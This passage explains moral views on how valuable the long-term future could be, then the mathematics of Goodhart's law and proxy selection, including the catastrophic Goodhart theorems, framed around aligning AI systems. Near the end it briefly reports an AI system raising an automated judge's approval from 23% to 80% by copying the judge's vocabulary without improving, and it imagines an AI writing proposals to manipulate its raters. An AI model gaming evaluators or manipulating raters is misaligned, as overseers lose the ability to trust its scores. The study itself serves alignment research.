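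So pluralism can make the best uses of resources more or less distinctive. For many familiar goods, diminishing returns seem more plausible than multiplying their values together. A loving and happy life with little knowledge is still a good life, but multiplication would make it almost worthless. Consciousness may be an exception. If nothing has value without it, a universe of machines that make discoveries but feel nothing would be worth no more than an empty one. A few all-or-nothing requirements like this would separate worthless uses of resources from valuable ones, but they wouldn't make the best of the valuable uses far better than the rest.

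## What share of possible value a good future captures

Forethought uses the term *common-sense utopia* for a future that most people today would consider ideal. In it, a hundred billion people live in the solar system at any one time, all extremely happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Science advances safely, bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and artificial minds suffer very little.

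Moral views differ enormously about how valuable this future is on the scale from 0 (extinction) to 1 (a best feasible future). *No Easy Eutopia* considers futures in which humanity survives but people try no harder than they do today to bring about the best possible outcomes. It calls a moral view *easygoing* if a wide range of the likely futures of this kind are mostly great on that view, and *fussy* if very few are. Fewer than about 1% counts as very few. The essay argues that nearly all plausible views are fussy.

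### Linear views

On a linear view, a future's share of the possible value is the fraction of reachable resources it uses, multiplied by how well it uses them relative to the best possible use. Both numbers have to be high for the share to be high. A civilisation that uses 70% of the resources 70% as well as possible achieves only 49% of the possible value, which is just short of mostly great.

About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. Common-sense utopia uses one star out of about 10²², so its share is at most 10⁻²². If value per unit of resources has a heavy tail, even a happy civilisation in every galaxy could achieve far less than the possible value.

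Instead of filling the universe, someone with a linear view might look for a way to create infinite value, or try to cooperate with distant civilisations they could never contact, by working out what those civilisations would do in return. People would try the most promising approaches first, so returns would diminish and a small civilisation might achieve much of what was possible. Forethought replies that such a view would still be fussy, because a future would be great only if people devoted it to a very unusual project.

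### A bound on the value of the universe

If value is bounded, common-sense utopia seems to capture a much larger share of possible value. Let one unit be the value that common-sense utopia would have on a linear view, so that humanity could add at most 10²² units. Suppose the value of a universe containing x units is x/(1 + x). If the universe contains nothing else of value, common-sense utopia raises the universe's value from 0 to 0.5, and using every reachable star raises it almost to 1, so utopia achieves about half of what is possible.

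The result changes if there is value elsewhere. Suppose other civilisations already contribute 9 units. The universe then has a value of 0.9 without humanity, and common-sense utopia raises it to 0.909. That increase is one eleventh of the 0.1 that humanity could add at most.

| Units of value elsewhere | Share achieved by common-sense utopia | Share achieved with half the reachable stars |
|---|---|---|
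| 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 0.09 | 1.0 |
| 1 million | 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 |
| 10²² | 2 × 10⁻²² | 0.67 |
| 10²⁴ | 10⁻²² | 0.50 |

In the last row, the shares are almost the same as on a linear view. Forethought thinks this is the realistic case, because the observable universe is probably a tiny part of the whole and other civilisations very likely exist beyond it. Tarsney and Thomas reach a similar conclusion about average and variable-value views. But the argument only works if those civilisations contain far more value than humanity could ever create. With a million units elsewhere, common-sense utopia captures very little of the possible value, but a civilisation that used half the reachable stars would come close to the maximum. So if intelligent life is extremely rare, a bound on the value of the universe could still make many large futures mostly great.

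### A bound on the difference humanity makes

If the bound applied only to the difference humanity makes, common-sense utopia could keep its value of 0.5 whatever the rest of the universe contains. The value of humanity adding d units would then be d/(1 + d).

Such views can favour the plan that is worse for the universe. In an example from *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022), a fair coin determines how much value exists elsewhere, and humanity must choose between two plans. The larger payoff is set to 1,000 here.

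| Units of value | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Elsewhere | 10 | 0 |
| Everywhere, with plan A | 20 | 10 |
| Everywhere, with plan B | 10 | 1,000 |

Suppose that plan A gives the universe 10 or 20 units of value, depending on a fair coin flip, and plan B gives it 10 or 1,000. Plan B is better by stochastic dominance. But on the difference-making view, a plan's value depends on how much it adds, and that value is always below 1. Plan A adds 10 units whether the coin lands heads or tails, which is worth 0.91. Plan B adds nothing on heads, so its expected value is below 0.5 however large its payoff on tails.

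Greaves and colleagues also show that people with such preferences can defeat their own purpose. Suppose two donors each choose between a safe project, which saves two lives but does as much harm as losing one, and a risky project, which saves four lives or none with equal probability. If both choose the risky project, exactly one will succeed. A donor who values a difference of d lives at d/(1 + d) gives the safe project 0.5 and the risky one 0.4. Both therefore choose the safe project, for a net gain of two lives, when together they could have saved four for certain. The objection is weaker if the bound applies to the difference that humanity as a whole makes, because everyone would then care about the same total. The conflict could arise only between humanity and other civilisations.

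Greaves and colleagues argue that wanting to make a difference isn't benevolence, which they take to be a desire for the world to be better, but they don't claim that it is always wrong. They consider whether it might instead be a way of making one's life more meaningful. Wanting a more meaningful life might justify a person's choice of charity, but it is a poor reason to call one future better than another.

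The online essay *Better difference-making views* proposes several repairs. One is to sort each option's outcomes from worst to best before comparing them with the outcomes of doing nothing. In the coin example, doing nothing gives 0 and 10, plan A gives 10 and 20, and plan B gives 10 and 1,000. The differences are 10 and 10 for plan A, and 10 and 990 for plan B, so plan B correctly comes out ahead.

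However, sorting can make the view fussy again. Suppose the range of our uncertainty about the value of the rest of the universe is much larger than any value humanity could add. A chance p of adding h units then raises nearly every position in the sorted list by about p × h. A one-in-10²² chance of a best feasible future would count for about as much as guaranteed utopia, as it does on a linear view.

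### Combining goods and bads

A bounded view also needs some way to combine good and bad things. *Separate aggregation* applies the curve separately to all the goods and all the bads, then subtracts the second result from the first. *Joint aggregation* subtracts the bads from the goods, then applies the curve once.

Suppose a civilisation contains ten star systems as good as common-sense utopia and one that is as bad as each of the others is good. Its value is 10/11 − 1/2, or about 0.41, under separate aggregation and 9/10 under joint aggregation. A smaller civilisation with five good systems and no bad ones has a value of about 0.83 under both. The smaller civilisation is therefore better under separate aggregation but worse under joint aggregation.

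The two methods' results differ even more at the largest scale. The table assumes that every system is either as good as common-sense utopia or bad to the same degree, and that common-sense utopia is the best possible use of a star.

| View | Common-sense utopia alone | All 10²² systems, one of them bad | All 10²² systems, 49% of them bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10⁻²² | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| Bound on the universe, with 10²⁴ units elsewhere | 10⁻²² | 1.0 | 0.02 |
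| Bound on the difference, separate aggregation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bound on the difference, joint aggregation | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If goods and bads are aggregated separately, a single bad system halves the value of a civilisation that fills the reachable universe, because the goods are worth almost exactly 1 and the bads from that system subtract 0.5. One system is as small a share of that civilisation as four millionths of a cent is of the world's current wealth, about $400 trillion.

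The bad part can also lie within the good societies themselves. Suppose every star system is an identical common-sense utopia in which the bads are a billionth as large as the goods. One such system is worth 0.5, and about 32,000 of them are worth 0.9999. Adding more then makes things worse. A billion are worth 0.5 again, and 10²² are worth practically nothing, even though each society seems wonderful on its own.

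A higher bound would make separate aggregation less fussy, but it would also make common-sense utopia worth a smaller share of the maximum, which removes the reason for having a bound. If the curve is x/(K + x), common-sense utopia has a value of about 1/(1 + K), and roughly K bad systems are enough to halve the value of the largest civilisation. For that civilisation to remain mostly great with 1% of its systems bad, K must be about 10²⁰, which makes common-sense utopia worth only about 10⁻²⁰. Separate aggregation is even fussier if the badness of suffering has no limit. With K at 1, one bad system then cancels all the value of a civilisation that fills the universe, and two make it worse than extinction.

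Joint aggregation avoids this sensitivity and is the one clearly easygoing option. But on that view, a universe in which nearly half of all inhabited systems are dystopias is almost as good as possible. And if goods and bads balance exactly, adding one utopia around one star raises the value from 0 to 0.5. MacAskill and his co-author, Fin Moorhouse, call this *scale tipping*, and find it strange that such a small change could turn a future no better than extinction into a great one. Variable-value views avoid scale tipping, because one more happy system hardly changes average welfare, but they are still easygoing only if they ignore the rest of the universe.

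Joint aggregation also has trouble with very bad futures. As with bounded utility, a floor on badness can make a gamble that risks any amount of further suffering better than accepting the suffering that already exists. If badness has no floor, extinction can easily become preferable to survival. If the worst feasible future were 10,000 times as bad as the best is good, a one-in-10,000 chance of it would make survival no better than extinction, even if every other possibility were a best feasible future. Extinction might still be worse if aliens would then settle the same galaxies and were more likely than humanity to create something terrible.

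### Doubts about the argument

Forethought concludes that easygoing views are only "a narrow slice" of the possibilities and have serious problems. But the number of views that share a feature doesn't measure how likely that feature is to be correct. Someone sure that guaranteed utopia is better than a 10% chance of a best feasible future can treat that judgement as evidence for whichever view fits it. Linear views require hoping for gambles that seem reckless, which isn't obviously easier to accept than scale tipping. The argument also leaves out views like Parfit's, on which some futures are too different to compare precisely.

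Even if the argument is right, modest improvements to ordinary futures still matter. The 0.5 threshold is only a convenient marker, and raising the value of the future from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth as much as raising it from 0.45 to 0.55. The argument therefore doesn't imply that people should risk everything to reach the best future.

Fragility can also make improving the future less worthwhile than it seems. Suppose the value of the future is the product of ten factors, each at 0.1. Raising one of them to its maximum of 1 increases the total only from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹. Improving one factor achieves much more if most of the others will go well anyway. With four factors at 0.9 and a fifth at 0.1, raising the fifth to 0.9 increases the total from 0.07 to 0.59. So the best opportunities may be in improving futures that are already close to going right, including by preventing a disaster that would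 disrupt them.

### Uncertainty between moral views

People unsure which view is correct might average the values the views assign, weighting each view by their credence in it. But they first have to put those values on a common scale. Forethought illustrates this problem with three utilitarian views. One has no bounds, one has both a ceiling and a floor, and one has only a ceiling.

| Future | Unbounded | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling only |
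|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

A safe option gives a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a best feasible future and a 5% chance of extinction. An ambitious option gives a 70% chance of a best feasible future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst feasible future.

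| Option | Unbounded | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling only | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Ambitious | 0.60 | 0.60 | −999.3 | −333 |

With equal credence in the three views, the safe option seems far better. Almost all of the gap comes from the view that puts a ceiling on value but no floor. Without that view, the ambitious option would be better, at 0.60 to 0.41, but a credence of one in 5,000 in that view is enough to reverse the result.

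This calculation assumes that the difference between extinction and a best feasible future matters equally on every view. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Someone using this scale to choose between two ways of helping a fixed number of people would then have had to cut the weight of the unbounded view to less than a billionth of its previous value. It seems odd to all but ignore the unbounded view because the universe is larger, since size matters most on that view.

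*Variance normalization* instead rescales the views so that they all have the same standard deviation across a fixed range of possible futures. Suppose a best feasible future has a probability of 10%, common-sense utopia 60%, extinction 29.5% and the worst feasible future 0.5%. The standard deviations are 0.31 for the unbounded view, 0.40 for the view with a ceiling and a floor, and 705 for the view with only a ceiling. Dividing each view's values by its standard deviation and averaging the results gives 0.70 for the safe option and 0.68 for the ambitious one. Forethought, using its own assumptions, also finds the safe option slightly ahead. But if the worst future has a probability of 1% and extinction 29%, the ambitious option leads 0.78 to 0.68.

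A third method compares the views in pairs. The unbounded and ceiling-only views agree about every choice involving only bad things, so it's natural to think the worst future is equally bad on both. The two views with a ceiling agree about every choice involving only good things, so a best feasible future should be equally good on both. On the resulting scale, a best feasible future is worth 10,000 on the unbounded view and 1 on the other two.

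| Method | Safe option | Ambitious option | Best future on the unbounded view, relative to the ceiling-and-floor view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction at 0, best future at 1 | 0.53 | −333 | 1 |
| Equal variance | 0.70 | 0.68 | 1.3 |
| Comparison in pairs | 167 | 1,667 | 10,000 |

The options' values are comparable only within a row. Forethought cautiously infers from the last two methods that unbounded views should have more influence than bounded ones, at least over choices between futures that are all better than extinction. In this example, though, equal variance gives unbounded views only a slight advantage, while comparison in pairs gives them an overwhelming one.

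The overwhelming advantage is hard to accept. Suppose common-sense utopia is worth about the same on every view, but a best feasible future is worth 10²² times as much on the unbounded view. Anyone with a credence above about one in 10²⁰ in the unbounded view would then have to rank a 1% chance of that future, with extinction otherwise, above guaranteed utopia. This is fanaticism again, but it now comes from a tiny probability that a moral theory is true rather than a tiny probability of success.

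Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, argues that averaging across theories can't easily avoid this problem. Insisting that all value is bounded doesn't help someone who gives any credence to a theory on which value is unbounded. And if all theories share one scale, for any theory there is another that ranks every option the same way but makes everything matter a trillion times as much. Such an *amplified* theory could be bounded and still outweigh an ordinary unbounded one. So letting the highest-stakes theory dominate doesn't reliably favour unbounded views.

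Variance normalization prevents any theory from dominating just by assigning larger numbers, but Baker objects that it leaves out real differences in what is at stake. He imagines someone with equal credence in Peter Singer's demanding view of our duties to the poor and in Dudeism, a film-inspired religion that teaches people to take it easy. Variance normalization would give the two views equal influence, even though a mistake seems much more serious if Singer is right.

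Some alternatives don't average values. People could follow the theory they find most likely, or imagine a parliament where delegates for each theory, seated in proportion to its credence, bargain over what to do. A majority vote among the three views would choose the safe option by two to one, but bargaining might lead to another plan. Forethought also mentions an argument that unbounded views should have little influence over our choices. Before learning what the universe was like, supporters of such a view would give up influence in a world like ours to gain more in possible worlds where vastly more value was attainable.

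### Aiming at a narrow target

A future that is a narrow target can still be likely if people aim at it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aircraft are common because engineers design them to fly. Similarly, people might pass through common-sense utopia on the way to something much better.

The most direct route would be for most people with power to work out what is best and want to bring it about. The essay argues that this is unlikely. People now agree that health and wealth are valuable, but that agreement may not last once they can pursue their ultimate aims directly. Similarly, two people who set out from the same place will still be close together after ten metres but could be far apart after a hundred miles. Even two utilitarians who care only about happiness would have to agree on exactly which experiences are best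 and which physical systems produce them most efficiently.

If there are objective moral truths, people might discover them and still not want to act on them. If there aren't, it is hard to see why everyone would reach the same precise answers on reflection. Advanced AI could help people reason better, but they might still start from different values or ask only how to get what they already want. Greater wealth might not make people much more generous. At a 5% return, billionaires could expect to earn about $800 billion a year from their investments, but they give away only around $50 billion.

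Compromise requires much less agreement. Suppose most people think common-sense utopia is nearly ideal, and a minority hold the total view. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave every other reachable galaxy to the minority. Both groups would get almost everything they wanted, since the minority would give up only one galaxy in 20 billion. People with different aims can also use the same resources to achieve both. If one group values bliss and another wisdom, they might create a society whose members are both blissful and wise.

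Such bargains work best when at least one side is easily satisfied. Two groups with linear views both want as many galaxies as possible, and if each group's ideal use of a galaxy is nearly worthless to the other, neither gains much by trading. Supporters of the correct linear view would then end up with roughly the share of resources they started with. Forethought guesses that if one person in 1,000 had altruistic preferences, altruists would make up about one in 100 of the people whose preferences are roughly linear. Even if these altruists all held the correct view, they would be far too few to make the future mostly great without large gains from trade.

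Threats could also spoil a compromise. Someone who doesn't care about animals might threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless others hand over resources. If people used 1% of all resources to carry out the worst possible threats, the future would lose 2 percentage points of its possible value on a classical utilitarian view that weighs goods and bads equally. If bads counted 100 times as much as goods, the whole future would be slightly worse than nothing. The result would be just as bad on a bounded view with separate aggregation, because 1% of 10²² star systems is far more than enough to bring the bads close to their limit. On a view with joint aggregation, the future could remain nearly ideal unless bads weighed very heavily.

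If people could prevent such threats, Forethought expects compromise to lead to a mostly-great future on all the views it considers except the linear ones. But compromise also requires that no small group gains all the power and that majorities don't ban what minorities value most. Its timing could matter too, because people who are not yet rich might accept a deal that gives them a comfortable life and leaves distant galaxies to others, whereas people who already have everything they need might want the galaxies as well.

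In an earlier book, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. He raised his estimate to between 5% and 10% because of these arguments about convergence and compromise. This is an average across possible futures, so a typical future need not achieve that share. For example, a 7% chance of a best feasible future, with almost nothing of value otherwise, would give an average in that range.

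## Selecting on a flawed measure when its error is independent of value

To hit a narrow target, people need a way to tell which options come close to it. Nobody can observe the value of a whole future, so they have to choose by a *proxy*, a measure that stands in for value, such as an expert's rating. Goodhart's law describes the risk of relying on a proxy. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The law's best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

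That wording leaves open how badly a measure fails, and how soon. Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, study both questions with a simple model,

U = V + X,

where U is an option's score on the proxy, V is its true value and X is the error. They assume that the error is independent of value, so knowing how good an option is gives no clue about how far the proxy misjudges it. Optimization means discarding every option that scores no higher than a threshold t and choosing at random among the rest. A higher t means harder optimization. Thomas and Kwa have in mind an AI system that produces research proposals for a person to rate, with the rating as U. They expect real errors to depend on value, but independence makes it possible to isolate the effect of the tails.

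If the error is independent of V, selection can't make the average V of the selected options lower than the average of the whole pool. Before selection, the options with any given error x have the same average V as the pool. Selection keeps those with V above t − x, and discarding the options with the lowest V can't reduce the average.

### Normal value and normal error

Suppose V and X both follow normal distributions with mean 0. Among options with a score of u, the average V is then

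u × (variance of V) / (variance of V + variance of X).

If the two variances are equal, V and X are interchangeable, so each accounts for half of the score on average. If the error's standard deviation is three times that of V, V accounts for a tenth of the score on average. In either case, the average V keeps rising in proportion to the score.

The table gives the average V of the selected options when both standard deviations are 1. The last column shows the average from selecting on V itself.

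| Share of options kept | Average V, selecting on U | Average V, selecting on V |
|---|---|---|
| Best 10% | 1.24 | 1.75 |
| Best 1% | 1.88 | 2.67 |
| Best 0.1% | 2.38 | 3.37 |
| Best one in a million | 3.50 | 4.95 |

The proxy achieves 71% as much as direct selection, however strict the selection. It wastes some of the effort but never stops working.

### Where extreme scores come from

This reassuring result depends on how quickly normal tails fall. Suppose value and error are independent standard normal variables, and an option's score, their sum, is 10. A value of 5 and an error of 5 are then about 70 billion times as likely as a value of 0 and an error of 10. One very large error is much rarer than a moderately large value combined with a moderately large error, so high-scoring options usually have both.

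Now suppose the probability densities of V and X are both proportional to e^(−√|x|), which has a heavy tail. A value of 0 and an error of 10 are then about four times as likely as 5 and 5. For a score of 100, a value of 0 and an error of 100 are about 60 times as likely as 50 and 50. Nearly all very high scorers therefore have one extreme component and one ordinary one. Exponential tails lie exactly between these cases, because every way of dividing a given score into two positive parts is equally likely.

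When value V and error X have the same heavy-tailed distribution, each is the extreme component half the time. But a small disadvantage for V becomes decisive at high scores. If V's distribution has the same shape but is half as wide, a score of 100 is about 60 times as likely to come entirely from error as entirely from value. For a score of 1,000, the ratio is nearly 500,000. Strong selection mostly finds whichever kind of extreme is more likely, which in this example is extreme error.

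### The two theorems

Thomas and Kwa proved one theorem for light-tailed error and one for heavy-tailed error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) restates both with precise conditions.

The theorem for light tails assumes that V has a finite mean and no upper limit, and that

P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) → 0 as t grows.

The average V of the selected options then grows without limit, whatever the tail of V. Normal error meets the condition: with a standard deviation of 1, the ratio is about 0.02 when t is 3 and 0.00003 when t is 10. Exponential error doesn't meet it, because its ratio is the same for every t.

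The theorem holds because options with higher V need less error to pass. For any level of value c, an option with V below c passes only if its error is greater than t − c, while an option with V above c + 1 passes with any error greater than t − c − 1. As t rises, errors above t − c become vanishingly rare compared with errors above t − c − 1, so options worth less than c disappear from the selection. This is true for every c, so the average V of the selected options eventually passes every level. With normal error, the same reasoning works for a gap of any size, so if V has a maximum, the average rises towards it.

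The theorem for heavy tails has three conditions.

- V has a finite mean.
- X is *subexponential*. If X₁ and X₂ are two independent errors, P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x) approaches 2 as x grows.
- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X. For some p greater than 1, tᵖ × P(V > t) / P(X > t) approaches 0 as t grows.

Under these conditions, the average V of the selected options returns to the average of the whole pool as selection gets stronger. Thomas and Kwa call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, though the result need not be a disaster.

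When errors follow a subexponential distribution, a large sum almost always comes from one large term. Two errors have twice as many chances as one to produce that term, so the probability that their sum exceeds x, divided by the probability that a single error does, approaches 2 as x grows. For exponential errors with rate 1, this ratio is 1 + x, which grows without limit because many large sums come from two moderately large terms. Every subexponential distribution is heavy-tailed, and the standard heavy-tailed distributions, including the Pareto and the lognormal, are subexponential. Heavy-tailed distributions that are not subexponential exist, but they are contrived.

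The proof divides the selected options according to V. For options with ordinary values, the tail of the error is nearly flat over the relevant range, so they pass at almost equal rates and their average V hardly changes. If the error is Pareto with exponent 2 and t is 10,000, an option with V = 5 is only 0.1% more likely to pass than one with V = 0. Options with a large V that is still well below t also need a large error to pass, and that combination is too rare to matter.

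The remaining options have a V close to t or higher, so they can pass with hardly any error. There are about P(V > t) / P(X > t) of them for each option that passes through error alone. Each has a value of at least roughly t, so together they add about t times that ratio to the average. This contribution vanishes only if the ratio shrinks faster than 1/t, so V's tail must be lighter than X's by more than a linear factor.

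### Value that is either 0 or 1

For a simple example, suppose half of all options have V = 1 and the rest have V = 0. The chance that a selected option is a good one is

P(V = 1 | U > t) = P(X > t − 1) / [P(X > t − 1) + P(X > t)].

The table compares normal error (standard deviation 1), exponential error (rate 1) and Pareto error (exponent 2, minimum 1).

| Share of options kept | Normal error | Exponential error | Pareto error |
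|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Best 10% | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Best 1% | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Best 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Best one in a million | 0.995 | 0.73 | 0.5005 |

A good option needs one unit less error to pass than a bad one. With normal error, the ratio of their chances of passing grows with the threshold t, and good options are 110 times as likely to pass when t is 5. With exponential error, they are e, or about 2.72, times as likely to pass once t is at least 1, so a selected option is good with probability 2.72/3.72, or 0.73. With Pareto error, the advantage shrinks at high thresholds, and good options are only 2% more likely to pass when t is 100. The best threshold in that case is 2, which keeps 62.5% of the options and makes 80% of the selection good.

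Statisticians noticed something similar decades ago. Andrade and O'Hagan (2006), in *Bayesian Robustness Modeling*, trace it to work by Bruno de Finetti in 1961, Dennis Lindley in 1968 and Philip Dawid in 1973. These statisticians wanted conclusions that one extreme observation couldn't distort, and they found that assuming heavy-tailed errors achieves this. If a bathroom scale shows 900 kilograms, we should conclude that the scale is broken and that the reading is no evidence about the person's weight. Being able to ignore such readings is useful to a statistician, but someone who selects the highest scores is selecting the very readings that should be ignored.

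Making the errors smaller helps, but it doesn't change the limit. If every Pareto error in the table were a tenth as large, 84% of the top 1% would be good options, up from 55%, but only 50.5% of the top one in a million would be. Lu and Smits (2026), in *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection*, prove that if the share of options kept stays the same, scaling down the error never reduces the proportion of selected options above any given level of value. This holds for every distribution of value and error, even if the two are dependent.

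The comparison has to hold the share of options selected fixed, though. With a fixed threshold, larger errors can raise the average V of the selected options because more of the mediocre ones fail. When value and error are normal and independent, this can happen only if more than about 80% of the pool would pass with an error-free proxy.

### Value and error with Pareto tails

When V is also heavy-tailed, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier and by how much. In the next table, V and X both follow Pareto distributions with a minimum of 1, and a lower exponent means a heavier tail. Each entry is the average V of the selected options.

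| Exponent of V | Exponent of X | No selection | t = 5 | t = 10 | t = 100 | t = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1.55 | 1.35 | 1.34 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.50 | 2.38 | 2.85 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.00 | 6.80 | 17.0 | 197 | 1,997 |

When the tail exponents are 4 for value (V) and 2 for error (X), P(V > t) / P(X > t) falls as 1/t², which is fast enough for catastrophic Goodhart. Mild selection still helps. The best threshold is about 5, which keeps 8% of the options, and raising it further eventually eliminates the gain.

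If the tail exponent is 2 for value and 4 for error, value has the heavier tail. The average V is then close to 2t at high thresholds, because nearly every high score comes mainly from value. The theorem for heavy tails still applies with V and X exchanged, so the average error returns to its original level.

Tail exponents of 3 for V and 2 for the error mark the borderline between a gain that disappears and one that grows. The ratio of V's tail to the error's tail falls exactly as 1/t, so as t rises, the rare options with a huge V keep adding the same amount to the average. The average V of the selected options settles at 3, twice the average of the pool.

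If both tails are Pareto, the gain disappears only when V's exponent is more than 1 higher than X's. Strong selection can therefore still raise the average V when error has the heavier tail. With exponents of 2.5 for V and 2 for X and a threshold of 10,000, only about one selected option in 100 has a very large V. Their average V is nearly 17,000, which raises the overall average to about 167, compared with 1.67 for the pool. The other 99% are no better than options chosen at random. Someone who picks a single selected option will probably gain nothing, although the expected gain is large and keeps rising with the threshold.

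Thomas and Kwa conclude that strong selection requires an error without a heavy tail if V has a light tail, and an error whose tail isn't much heavier than V's if V has a heavy tail. People rarely know which kind of tail V has, so the safe course is to look for a proxy with light-tailed errors.

### When more selection is useless or harmful

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, use nearly the same model but ask whether the proxy is still a good measure among the options that score highest on it. They calculate the correlation between proxy and goal within the top-scoring fraction of options as that fraction shrinks. They call the result *weak Goodhart* if the correlation approaches zero, which makes further optimization useless, and *strong Goodhart* if it becomes negative, which makes further optimization harmful.

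Suppose the goal is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. With exponential error, the correlation falls to exactly zero once the threshold is high enough. The average goal then stays constant, at 0.58 if the error has a rate of 1 and 0.90 if it has a rate of 10. With power-law error, the average goal rises at first, then falls back to its level without selection, and the correlation turns negative before it approaches zero.

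Among options that pass the threshold, value and score can be negatively correlated even though value is part of the score. This happens because, under a power law, the average amount by which an error exceeds a threshold is proportional to the threshold. Suppose again that the error is Pareto with exponent 2, V is either 0 or 1, and the threshold is 10. Options with V = 0 need an error above 10, and those that pass have an average error of 20 and so an average score of 20. Options with V = 1 need an error above only 9, and those that pass have an average error of 18 and so an average score of 19, which is lower than the average for options with V = 0.

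This harm is relative to stopping earlier. In the Pareto table, moving the threshold from 5 to 100 with exponents of 4 and 2 lowers average V from 1.67 to 1.35, which is still above the pool's 1.33. Under independence, even strong Goodhart can't push the average below where it began. (El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a case with dependent error in which the goal becomes infinitely bad.)

Correlation among top scorers can be a poor guide to what selection achieves. In the normal example with equal variances, the correlation between U and V is 0.71 in the whole pool, 0.30 in the top-scoring 1% and 0.19 in the top-scoring one in a million. El-Mhamdi and Hoang count this as a very weak form of Goodhart's law because the correlation approaches zero, though extremely slowly. But average V keeps rising however strict the selection becomes. The correlation falls largely because the top scorers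 have similar scores, which leaves little variation in U to explain their differences in V.

Their general conclusion that strong Goodhart occurs if the error has a heavier power-law tail than the goal also needs a qualification. Their formula supports this only if the exponents differ by more than 1. If the exponents differ by less, the constant in the formula changes sign and the correlation among top scorers is positive, as in the example with exponents of 2.5 and 2.

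How soon harm begins also depends on the goal's tail. For a goal with an upper limit and power-law error, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough rule that selection should keep at least a share √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options, where ρ is the overall correlation between proxy and goal. With a correlation of 0.99, the minimum share is about 14%. Keeping only the best 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule doesn't carry over to goals without an upper limit. In one of their examples, the goal follows a power law with exponent 6, the error has exponent 2.5, and the overall correlation is above 0.9999. Strong Goodhart appears only when selection keeps about one option in four million.

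They couldn't solve the case of lognormal error. Their numerical results for a goal between 0 and 1 suggest that the average rises, falls and then rises again to a new high, though they warn that the calculations may be unreliable. Thomas and Kwa's theorem implies that the average must eventually return to that of the pool, because lognormal error is subexponential and the goal has an upper limit.

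Stricter selection can also do harm when the error has no tail. In *A Bias of Screening*, Lagziel and Lehrer (2019) imagine a journal where 10% of submitted papers deserve an A−, 40% a B+, 40% a B− and 10% a C+. Referees grade a paper correctly 80% of the time. Otherwise they are equally likely to place it two grades too high or two grades too low.

| Papers the journal accepts | Share of submissions | Share of accepted papers that deserve an A− |
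|---|---|---|
| Graded A− or higher | 13% | 69% |
| Graded A or higher | 5% | 20% |
| Graded A+ | 1% | 100% |

Raising the bar from A− to A excludes the excellent papers that referees graded correctly. Most of the papers that still pass are B+ papers with a lucky grade, and only the very highest bar excludes these too. So although the theorem for light tails guarantees good results from sufficiently strong selection, average V can fall before selection becomes that strong.

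Lagziel and Lehrer prove that this can happen with any bounded, varying quantity V. For some independent and symmetric error, one threshold brings the average V of those selected as close as desired to the maximum, while a higher threshold brings it back down to the pool's average. Raising the threshold can't lower the average if a higher score always shifts the odds towards higher values, a condition called the *monotone likelihood ratio property*. Normal errors satisfy this condition, but the referees' errors don't, because an A is worse evidence of excellence than an A−.

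### Choosing the best of many options

People often generate several options and take the highest-scoring one instead of setting a threshold. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study this procedure for AI systems that produce n answers and keep the best-scoring one. They assume that the chance of a score above x falls at least about as fast as e^(−x^θ), which allows a heavy tail when θ is below 1. The expected score of the chosen answer then grows no faster than about (log n)^(1/θ). They conclude that this procedure avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart, by which they mean that the proxy score can't grow out of control.

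That bound is on U, however, and doesn't guarantee a high V. Suppose again that V is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and let the chance of an error above x be e^(−√x), so θ is one half. Zhang and colleagues' bound applies, and the score of the best option grows only as the square of log n. But the error is subexponential, so the best of a million options has V = 1 only about 51% of the time.

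## When error depends on value and optimization is limited

The theorems about light- and heavy-tailed error assume that an option's error X is independent of its value V. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, finds this implausible. People adopt a proxy because it tracks value in familiar conditions, and it misleads them when conditions change. Smiling faces usually indicate happy people, but they would not in a world with far more smiling dolls than people. Similarly, an expert who judges ordinary research proposals well could be unable to judge one that a very capable AI system had written to manipulate its readers.

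Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, reports a small real case in which a revised prompt raised an automated judge's approval rate for an AI system's explanations from 23% to 80%. The system had picked up the judge's preferred vocabulary, but its precision at identifying defects hadn't changed.

### Light-tailed errors that depend on value

Without independence, it is not enough for errors to be light-tailed and average zero at every level of value, as a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues shows. Value, V, follows a standard normal distribution. Options with V between −1 and 1 have a normal error with mean 0 and variance 4, and all other options have no error. The table compares the average V of options that score above a threshold in this pool and in one where every option has the same kind of error.

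| Threshold | Every option has the error | Only options with V between −1 and 1 have it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
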